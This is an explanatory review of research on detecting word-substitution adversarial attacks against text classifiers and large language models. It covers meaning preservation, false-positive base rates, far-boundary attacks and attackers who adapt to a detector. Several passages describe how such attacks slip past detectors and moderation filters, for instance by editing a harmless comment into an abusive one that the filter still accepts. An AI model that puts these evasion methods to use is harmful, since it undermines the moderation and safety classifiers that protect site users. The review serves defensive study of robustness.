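Researchers from Gardner's group labelled at least 100 reviews and their edited versions, none of which they had edited themselves. They found the original and edited reviews about equally easy to label, so the edited ones are not simply confusing. The weaker classifiers had learned to rely on words such as "romantic" and "horror", which tend to appear in positive and negative reviews respectively, but which the crowd workers had no reason to change.

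### What this means for detectors

The label-conflict rule compares the classifier's answer for an input with the stored label of a near-duplicate. It works only if the two texts have the same correct label.

| Right label after the edit | Classifier's answer, compared with the stored label | Explanation | Does the rule flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Harmless edit | No |
| Same | Different | Attack or ordinary error | Yes |
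| Different | Different | Real change, which the classifier noticed | Yes, wrongly |
| Different | Same | Real change, which the classifier missed | No, although the answer is wrong |

Suppose a site had stored the originals of the expert-edited reviews, and all the edited versions counted as near-duplicates. The rule would flag the 84.2% that BERT labelled correctly and let through the 15.8% it got wrong. If the site then replaced BERT's answers on the flagged reviews with the stored labels, it would make every correct answer wrong.

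Experts wrote these reviews to reverse the label, and ordinary revisions probably reverse it much less often. But if a site received as many such reversals as successful attacks, nearly half of the rule's alarms would be false. An operator with the original on file can identify the false alarms by checking the changed words. A person can quickly see that replacing "sick" with "happy" changes a verdict on a film and that replacing "script" with "hand" doesn't.

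Detectors that alter words have a related problem, because they rely on their own changes preserving the correct label. *Double Perturbation* (2021) reports a test of this on 100 successful attacks, in which annotators judged the sentiment of texts before and after a synonym substitution. The judged sentiment stayed the same for 85% of the originals and 71% of the versions that the attack had made vulnerable to the substitution. Some of the changes were probably ordinary disagreement, since participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study gave even unaltered texts the expected label only 88.8% of the time. Even so, replacing a word with a listed synonym may change the correct label.

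Detectors that look for signs of editing could also flag honest revisions. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell their revised reviews from the originals, and it was right 77.3% of the time, even though people had made all the edits and none were meant to fool a classifier.

### Do word-substitution attacks keep the meaning?

An attack is supposed to leave the correct label unchanged, but the program that makes the edit can't guarantee this. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, tested this with texts that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT and others that a genetic algorithm had altered to fool an LSTM. Raters scored their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Earlier studies had often asked how similar the two texts were, but people may call texts similar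 just because few words differ.

TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues proposed. In one case, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The survey had only 10 participants, according to Dyrmishi and colleagues.

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits to create TF-adj. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 between sentence embeddings and 0.9 between the vectors of each word and its substitute, and added a grammar check. The ratings rose to about 4, but the attack's success rate on IMDB reviews fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. Most of TextFooler's successful attacks had relied on substitutes that the stricter limits ruled out.

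This doesn't mean that detectors work only on clumsy attacks. In the March 2026 comparison, RTD-Guard caught nearly all the texts altered by TF-adj.

In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study of nine attacks, 378 participants labelled some texts positive or negative. For others, they saw the original and altered versions together and rated how well the meaning had survived, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

| Texts | Participants gave the original's label | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
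|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 2.11 |

A text can lose some of its meaning and keep its label. TextFooler's texts were rated low for preserving meaning, but participants labelled them almost as well as the originals. Most of these attacks were therefore valid, because the definition used for adversarial texts depends on the label.

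Participants gave 44.6% of BAE's texts a different label from the original's. The task has only two labels, so they agreed with the classifier on those texts. If people mislabel altered texts as often as originals, the correct label really had changed for about 43% of BAE's texts. If BAE instead made many texts so unclear that people had to guess, the correct label had changed for fewer, but more had no clear label. Either way, a detector that doesn't flag such a text may not have missed a real adversarial text.

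The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether participants gave the right label, so a low share of modified words doesn't guarantee that an attack has preserved the label. However, the ratings for meaning did fall as more words changed.

BAE does poorly because a word can fit a sentence without meaning the same as the original. BERT can fill the gap in "the film was ___" with either "good" or "bad", since both are plausible. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers tended to disagree that attackers' substitutes preserved the meaning, whether or not they saw the surrounding sentence. Thesaurus-based attacks make a different kind of mistake. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) reports that attacks using WordNet ignore differences between a word's senses, which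 is how "script" became "hand".

People are better than the older attack programs at changing a classifier's answer while preserving a text's meaning and grammar. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), participants edited reviews by hand while a classifier responded to their changes. When the researchers counted only texts that kept their meaning and stayed grammatical, the number that qualified fell sharply for the programs and less for the people.

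Language models may since have reversed that order, at least for longer rewrites. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026), people and Llama 3.3 reworded personal stories to mislead a lie detector. In May 2026, 349 raters judged how realistically each version followed from a three-sentence summary of the original. Llama's versions did about as well as the originals, while the human ones did worse, and the researchers discarded the 70 lowest-rated. This test is looser than asking whether the meaning is the same, because a rewrite could fit a short summary and still change important details. The edits were also much larger than a few words.

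### Why embedding similarity is a weak judge

If people can't check every pair of texts, an operator might compare the texts' sentence embeddings instead. But networks learn word meanings largely from context, and antonyms occur in similar contexts. "The acting was good" and "the acting was bad" are both ordinary sentences, so the vectors for "good" and "bad" can end up close together.

The unchanged words hide the difference further. In a simplified model, a text's embedding is the average of its word vectors, which all have length 1 and are unrelated to one another. If an edit replaces a share *s* of the words, and each new word has a cosine similarity of *c* to the old one, the similarity of the two texts is

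*cos = 1 − s(1 − c)*.

For the edit from "tolerant" and "sick" to "amused" and "happy", *s* is 0.057. Even if the new words were unrelated to the old ones (*c* = 0), the similarity would be 0.94, well above the minimum of 0.84 that Li and colleagues require. In a review as long as the *Caddyshack II* one, replacing two words with unrelated ones would leave a similarity of 0.983, which passes even the 0.98 minimum for TF-adj.

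Word order can matter too. "The sequel is better than the original" and "the original is better than the sequel" contain the same words, so their similarity in this model is exactly 1. Real encoders account for order and context and should do better, but they still have to detect a small difference between two mostly identical texts.

Comparing the swapped words directly avoids diluting the change across the whole sentence. When Morris and colleagues removed the sentence-embedding requirement from TF-adj, its success rate on IMDB rose from 13.9% to 45.0%. Removing the word-vector requirement raised it to 87.1%, so that requirement blocked many more substitutions. Unlike ordinary word vectors, these came from a method designed to push antonyms apart.

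An automatic score can badly misjudge meaning, as a 2024 competition showed. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks by six teams on classifiers that detect misinformation. Twelve annotators checked 600 successful attacks on a fact-checking model, 100 from each team. Two annotators judged each pair of texts, with the differences highlighted, and a third settled disagreements.

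Three teams that relied on replacing words preserved the meaning in only 7%, 11% and 14% of cases. The team with 7% used BeamAttack, which Fazla and colleagues later applied to news articles. Yet its texts averaged 0.84 on BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Another team, which replaced characters as well as words, scored only 0.78, although annotators found that 96% of its texts kept their meaning.

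Fact-checking is unusually sensitive to small edits. Changing a year from 1990 to 1991 can make a true claim false, but the same change wouldn't affect whether a film review is positive. An operator therefore has to judge a replacement by the classifier's task, which a general similarity score doesn't take into account.

### When the meaning changes but the answer doesn't

A classifier can also fail by keeping its answer when an edit should change it. In about 16% of the expert-edited pairs, BERT labelled the original correctly and then gave the edited version the same label, though the edit had reversed the opinion.

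An attacker could take a harmless comment that a moderation filter accepts and make it abusive by changing a word or two, choosing words that have little effect on the filter's output. The result is adversarial in the ordinary sense, because a human reader would label it correctly and the filter doesn't. But it doesn't meet the usual formal condition that the classifier's answer must change, because that condition is meant for edits that leave the correct answer the same.

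Detectors that flag unstable answers are likely to miss such a text. If the new word has no effect on the classifier's answer, masking it or replacing it with a synonym won't change the answer either, so the answer looks as stable as it does for a clean text. The label-conflict rule also misses the text, because the classifier's answer matches the stored label. A second classifier can expose the error if its answer depends on the changed word. Better training also helps. Adding the revised reviews to BERT's training data raised its accuracy on such edits from 88.3% to 93.9%, with no loss on the originals.

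### Ordinary mistakes and attacks

A classifier also makes mistakes on texts that nobody has altered. Such a text meets both of Li and colleagues' conditions, because the classifier's answer is wrong and the text has the highest possible similarity to the original, which is itself. A misclassified text is adversarial only if someone altered it to cause the mistake.

Nguyen-Son and colleagues designed SEPP to treat both kinds as misclassified. One of their examples is an unaltered review whose writer prefers a humbler version of a film to Spielberg's version with Tom Cruise. The CNN gave "positive" a probability of 0.58, while the other four classifiers gave it between 0.05 and 0.12, a gap of 0.46 to 0.53. For the altered *Caddyshack II* review, the gap was 0.35 to 0.57. All four classifiers disagreed with the CNN on both reviews, so their answers don't clearly show which one was altered.

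An operator who only wants correct labels doesn't need to know which of the two reviews is an attack. Both need a different label, which the other classifiers or a human reviewer can supply. This is a good reason to use a detector of misclassified texts even if it can't distinguish attacks from other errors.

The difference between an altered text and a clean one that the model mislabels matters when the operator wants to act against the author. The CNN mislabels about 11% of clean IMDB reviews, so suspending every account whose review it gets wrong would punish many honest people. To act against authors, count attacks or collect examples of an attacker's methods, the operator needs evidence that someone altered the text, such as a stored original or a series of nearly identical queries.

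## How far the test results carry over to real use

Published scores probably overstate how well these detectors would protect a real site, because most tests use conditions that a site's operator can't count on. In these tests, about half the texts are adversarial, the attack stops as soon as it succeeds, the attacker doesn't try to evade the detector, and the target is BERT or an older model.

### When attacks are rare

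In the March 2026 comparison by Zhu and colleagues, RTD-Guard, which masks the words that look most out of place, caught 98.1% of the AG News items altered by PWWS or BAE at a false positive rate of 10%. Suppose, for illustration, that one text in 1,000 on a real site is adversarial. In a million texts, the detector would catch 981 of the 1,000 adversarial ones but also flag 99,900 of the 999,000 clean ones, so only about 1% of the texts it flagged would be adversarial.

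If *π* is the share of texts that are adversarial, *R* the true positive rate and *F* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

*P = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)*.

The table gives this share for different values of *π* and *F*. It assumes that the detector still catches 98.1% of adversarial texts at the lower false positive rates, which is optimistic.

| Share of texts that are adversarial | Alarms that are right, *F* = 10% | *F* = 1% | *F* = 0.1% |
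|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 52% | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |

If one text in 1,000 is adversarial, a detector needs a false positive rate of about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be correct. Zhu and colleagues report no detection rates at false positive rates below 10%, the rate Yoo and colleagues used in 2022. Colombo and colleagues instead set their detector to catch 90% of adversarial texts. It then wrongly flags 29.0% of clean texts when the target model is RoBERTa, and slightly more when it is BERT.

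Nguyen-Son and colleagues don't give a false positive rate for VoteTRANS, which checks a text's label by a vote among versions with synonyms swapped in, but their other figures imply one. In one of its most accurate tests, VoteTRANS wrongly flagged 4 of 250 clean texts, or 1.6%. In another test, against an attack that misspells words, it flagged none of the 250. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, because a detector with that rate would flag none of 250 clean texts about one time in twenty. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean texts with no false alarms.

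Only the detectors that store earlier queries come close to a false positive rate low enough for real use. Blacklight had a rate of 0.49% on film reviews, and Chen and colleagues set the threshold of their image detector so that it flagged 0.1% of the training images. Both need the attacker's trial queries, so they can't replace a detector that judges a single text.

Detectors with similar AUCs can differ in how often they wrongly flag clean texts. Colombo and colleagues' two versions of the Mahalanobis detector had almost the same AUC with BERT as the target. But when set to catch 90% of the adversarial texts, the version that uses the last layer wrongly flagged 49.7% of the clean ones, while the version that uses the final scores wrongly flagged 32.3%.

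The harm from false alarms depends on what the site does with flagged texts. Deleting 99,900 honest posts to stop 981 attacks would be unreasonable. But if the site instead sends flagged texts to a slower, more accurate classifier, each false alarm only uses a little computing time. The second classifier would process about a tenth of all texts, including 98% of the attacks.

The operator could also act only when two detectors agree. If their errors on clean texts were independent, two detectors with false positive rates of 10% would both flag only 1% of clean texts. But the same unusual texts would probably trigger both, so the gain would be smaller. It would also help to run the detector only where attacks are common, perhaps on new accounts. If one text in ten there were adversarial, about half of the alarms would be correct even at a false positive rate of 10%.

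### Attacks that stop at the decision boundary

A typical attack stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes, so the classifier often gives its wrong answer with low confidence. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, argue that many detectors rely on this low confidence. They found that RDE, which measures how unusual a text's representation is, mostly caught adversarial texts for which BERT gave two labels similar probabilities and tended to miss those that BERT misclassified with high confidence.

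To remove this shortcut, they continued the attacks until the classifier gave the wrong label a probability of at least 90% (70% on one data set). They call the results far-boundary adversarial texts. These don't always need more edits than ordinary adversarial texts. In a news item about Spike TV's "Video Game Awards Show", changing "Video" to "tv" gave the wrong label a probability of 57%, while changing "Game" to "play" instead gave 90%. The far-boundary texts also kept the original's meaning about as well. On SST-2, the collection of short film-review sentences, raters scored them 3.90 out of 5 for this, compared with 3.96 for ordinary adversarial texts.

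ADDMU, the detector that Yin and colleagues built for such texts, looks for two kinds of uncertainty that a confident answer can hide:

1. *Data uncertainty.* Mask random words in 100 copies of the input, between 10% and 40% of the words in each, and measure how much confidence in the first answer the classifier loses on average.
2. *Model uncertainty.* Run the classifier ten times with a random 20% of its internal units switched off, and measure how much the probabilities vary.

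If *y* is the first answer and *zᵢ* are the *N* masked copies, the data uncertainty is

*DU = (1/N) Σ (1 − p(y | zᵢ))*.

ADDMU then finds the share of clean texts at least as uncertain as the input on each measure, and multiplies the two shares. A smaller product makes the text more suspicious. If 5% of clean texts are at least as uncertain on each measure, the product is 0.0025.

The table shows the share of adversarial texts that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 10%, with BERT as the target and TextFooler as the attack. The first row is the simplest detector, which flags a text if the classifier's confidence in its prediction is low.

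| Detector | SST-2, ordinary | SST-2, far-boundary | AG News, ordinary | AG News, far-boundary | Yelp, ordinary | Yelp, far-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 64.0% | 31.2% | 95.2% | 82.0% | 73.9% | 66.0% |
| RDE | 62.9% | 31.9% | 96.0% | 71.9% | 72.0% | 31.5% |
| Perplexity | 31.2% | 41.9% | 76.1% | 83.3% | 45.7% | 49.9% |
| FGWS | 62.9% | 61.8% | 83.0% | 84.8% | 67.1% | 72.2% |
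| ADDMU | 67.1% | 62.0% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 78.7% | 72.8% |

On ordinary adversarial texts, RDE does no better than checking the classifier's confidence, except on AG News, where it does slightly better. This supports the suspicion that RDE partly measures closeness to the decision boundary. Its detection rate on Yelp falls by more than half when the attack goes further. Perplexity and FGWS, which look for odd or rare words, do as well or better when this happens, probably because longer attacks tend to leave more such words in the text.

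Yin and colleagues go too far in describing the older detectors as worse than random guessing on far-boundary texts. They compare F1 scores such as RDE's 45.0% on SST-2 with the 50% that flipping a coin for every text would give, but a coin would also flag half of the clean texts. Flagging a random 10% of all texts gives an F1 of only 16.7%, so RDE is still well above chance, and its AUC on far-boundary texts is 0.815.

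ADDMU holds up best, but not on every dataset. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, it caught 68.9% of TextFooler's ordinary adversarial texts and 53.6% of the far-boundary ones. It also takes a lot of computation, roughly 200 runs of the classifier per text with the settings for topic and sentiment classification. The operator needs to be able to switch off parts of the network, which online services seldom allow.

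No published study has yet tested RTD-Guard this way. Zhu and colleagues say adversarial texts are fragile partly because they lie close to the decision boundary, and in their three worked examples the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer was only between 0.54 and 0.72. That is a reason to expect lower scores on texts far from the boundary. However, when the classifier is more confident in a wrong answer, its confidence can fall further once the right words are masked. FGWS also measures a fall in confidence after changing suspicious words, and its scores barely dropped against TextFooler.

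Ordinary tests can also understate how well a detector works, because some of the texts it misses may not be adversarial. Yin and colleagues asked crowd workers to label SST-2 sentences that BAE had altered. The workers gave the opposite label from the original's to 59.7% of the sentences that ADDMU missed and 13.6% of those it caught. In one missed sentence, BAE had changed a "bright sheen" to a "bad sheen", so the classifier's new answer was correct. Leaving out the sentences with reversed labels would raise ADDMU's detection rate from 45.9% to about 65%.

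Results also vary between test sets for no obvious reason. On Yelp reviews altered by TextFooler to fool BERT, RDE caught 72.0% in Yin and colleagues' test and 95.8% in Zhu and colleagues', although the two groups' results on AG News are almost identical. A detector trained on one attack's output may also have memorised only the replacements that attack uses most often.

### Attackers who know about the detector

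In most tests the attacker tries to fool only the classifier, and the detector then checks the result. An informed attacker knows about the detector and looks for a text that gets past both. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* reports both kinds of test for RS&V, which replaces many random words and takes a vote, with FGWS for comparison. The table shows how many AG News items had the right label after the detector corrected the ones it flagged. The target was a CNN, and the figures are averages over five attacks.

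| Defence | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker takes it into account |
|---|---|---|
| FGWS | 77.1% | 47.6% |
| RS&V | 86.0% | 84.8% |

Without any defence, the CNN labelled between 37% and 39% of the items correctly. (The paper gives two different figures for TextFooler.) An informed attacker therefore removes most of FGWS's benefit but hardly any of RS&V's. The researchers suggest that RS&V's random choices make it hard for an attack program to detect which changes are helping.

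Nguyen-Son and colleagues ran a similar test of VoteTRANS. The PWWS attack succeeded against an undefended CNN on 88.8% of AG News items and 100% of IMDB reviews. When the attack also had to get past WDR, which hides one word at a time, those rates fell to 5.2% and 16.4%. With VoteTRANS in place of WDR, they were 0.4% and 4.3%.

These are good results, and they show that knowing about a detector is not always enough to beat it. But both groups only added an obstacle to existing attack programs, and neither designed a new attack around the detector's weak points. Such an attack can be much more effective. Blacklight stopped TextFooler every time but usually failed against an attack that independent researchers had adapted to it. Those researchers had more reason to find weaknesses than a detector's own makers.

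Zhu and colleagues did not test RTD-Guard against an attacker who knows about it. Their threat model lets the attacker query the classifier and see its confidence, but doesn't specify whether the attacker knows a detector is in use. Since RTD-Guard uses a public model without modification, an operator shouldn't rely on keeping it secret. Colombo and colleagues point out that attackers can't compute gradients through their detector, LAROUSSE, but this gives little protection against word-substitution attacks, most of which work by trial and error and don't need gradients.

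### Short texts

Comments, headlines and chat messages are often no longer than a sentence, and short texts give every kind of detector less evidence. Hiding one word can change the classifier's prediction on a clean sentence as easily as on an adversarial one, and a short text has fewer unaltered words to indicate the right label.

Nguyen-Son and colleagues tested three detectors on texts of different lengths that PWWS had altered to fool DistilBERT. The table shows F1 scores.

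| Texts | Average length in words | FGWS | WDR | VoteTRANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 236 | 89.5% | 92.1% | 96.9% |
| AG News items | 39 | 89.5% | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| One-sentence film reviews | 19 | 78.9% | 74.1% | 83.8% |

The detectors do about as well on 39-word texts as on 236-word texts, but each scores more than 10 points lower when the length is halved from 39 words. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the news items also involve a different task. A news item about a football match contains many words that point to sport, while a 19-word review may contain one word of praise. ADDMU shows the same pattern, catching 99.2% of the AG News items that TextFooler had altered but only 78.7% of the Yelp reviews, which are about four times as long.

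In an analysis of one-sentence reviews, Nguyen-Son and colleagues traced 40.7% of VoteTRANS's misses to originals that were easy to attack. They argue that such texts do little harm because their sentiment is unclear anyway. They also argue that people easily recognise altered short texts as unnatural, so a site should have someone recheck the suspicious ones. Rechecking is reasonable for a small site, but on a large one short texts may be the bulk of the traffic, and a high false positive rate would produce far too many to check.

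### Large language models as targets

Nearly all the detection results so far are for BERT, closely related models or older networks. Many operators could now use a large language model to label their texts instead, so it matters how often changing a few words still causes such a model to mislabel a text.

How far the test results carry over to real use depends on how the attacker chooses the words. PromptAttack fooled GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B at most 1.15% of the time, even after Sultana and colleagues removed its limits on how many words it could change and how far the meaning could drift. But PromptAttack doesn't identify what the target's answer depends on. Sultana and colleagues' own attacks do, and they succeeded in 25% to 100% of cases. However, those attacks rewrite whole messages, so their success rates are weak evidence about small edits.

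Attacks that search for the right words can also succeed with small edits, at least against small models. *PivotAttack* fooled Qwen2.5 on 93.5% of the texts from Yahoo. GPT-4o seems harder to fool this way, since Guo and colleagues had to change almost three times as many words in Yelp reviews as they did for BERT. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) compares several word-substitution attacks on language models, so researchers still don't regard the problem as solved. GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024, and these results may not hold for the much stronger models released since.

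Some of the reassuring evidence is very weak. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, report that TextFooler fooled BERT on 45 of 48 short texts but never fooled Flan-T5, a language model from Google. The Flan-T5 test apparently used only seven texts, so the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35%. The version of Flan-T5 tested has only 250 million parameters, about twice as many as BERT. BERT also labelled just 48% of the unaltered texts correctly in a two-label task, which suggests that something was wrong with the set-up.

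It is unclear whether detectors tuned on BERT-sized classifiers would work with a large language model as the target. Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard only with BERT and leave the security of large language models to future work. The closest evidence comes from a much smaller change, in which Yin and colleagues replaced BERT with a BiLSTM on SST-2. RDE's F1 score against TextFooler fell from 72.8% to 15.6%, about the level of flagging texts at random. FGWS and ADDMU did better than they had with BERT, scoring 86.2% and 93.7%. A detector that depends on the layout of one network's representations may therefore fail on another network, while one that uses the classifier's outputs has a better chance of working.

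Several detectors would also need changes before they could run. RDE needs the model's internal numbers and a set of labelled training texts, and an operator who prompts a commercial model may have neither. FGWS uses word counts from the classifier's training data, so it would need another source for them. RTD-Guard needs a confidence value, and its threshold would have to be reset because language models may express confidence on a different scale. It would also need a discriminator trained in the language of the texts. VoteTRANS needs only the model's output labels, but hundreds of calls per text would be expensive with a large model.

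If small edits rarely fool the new target, successful attacks become rarer, which makes the base-rate problem worse. Suppose again that one text in 1,000 is an attempted attack, and that 1.15% of attempts succeed, which is PromptAttack's best result. Only about one text in 87,000 would fool the model. A detector that caught 98.1% of those texts at a false positive rate of 10% would raise nearly 9,000 alarms for each one it found.
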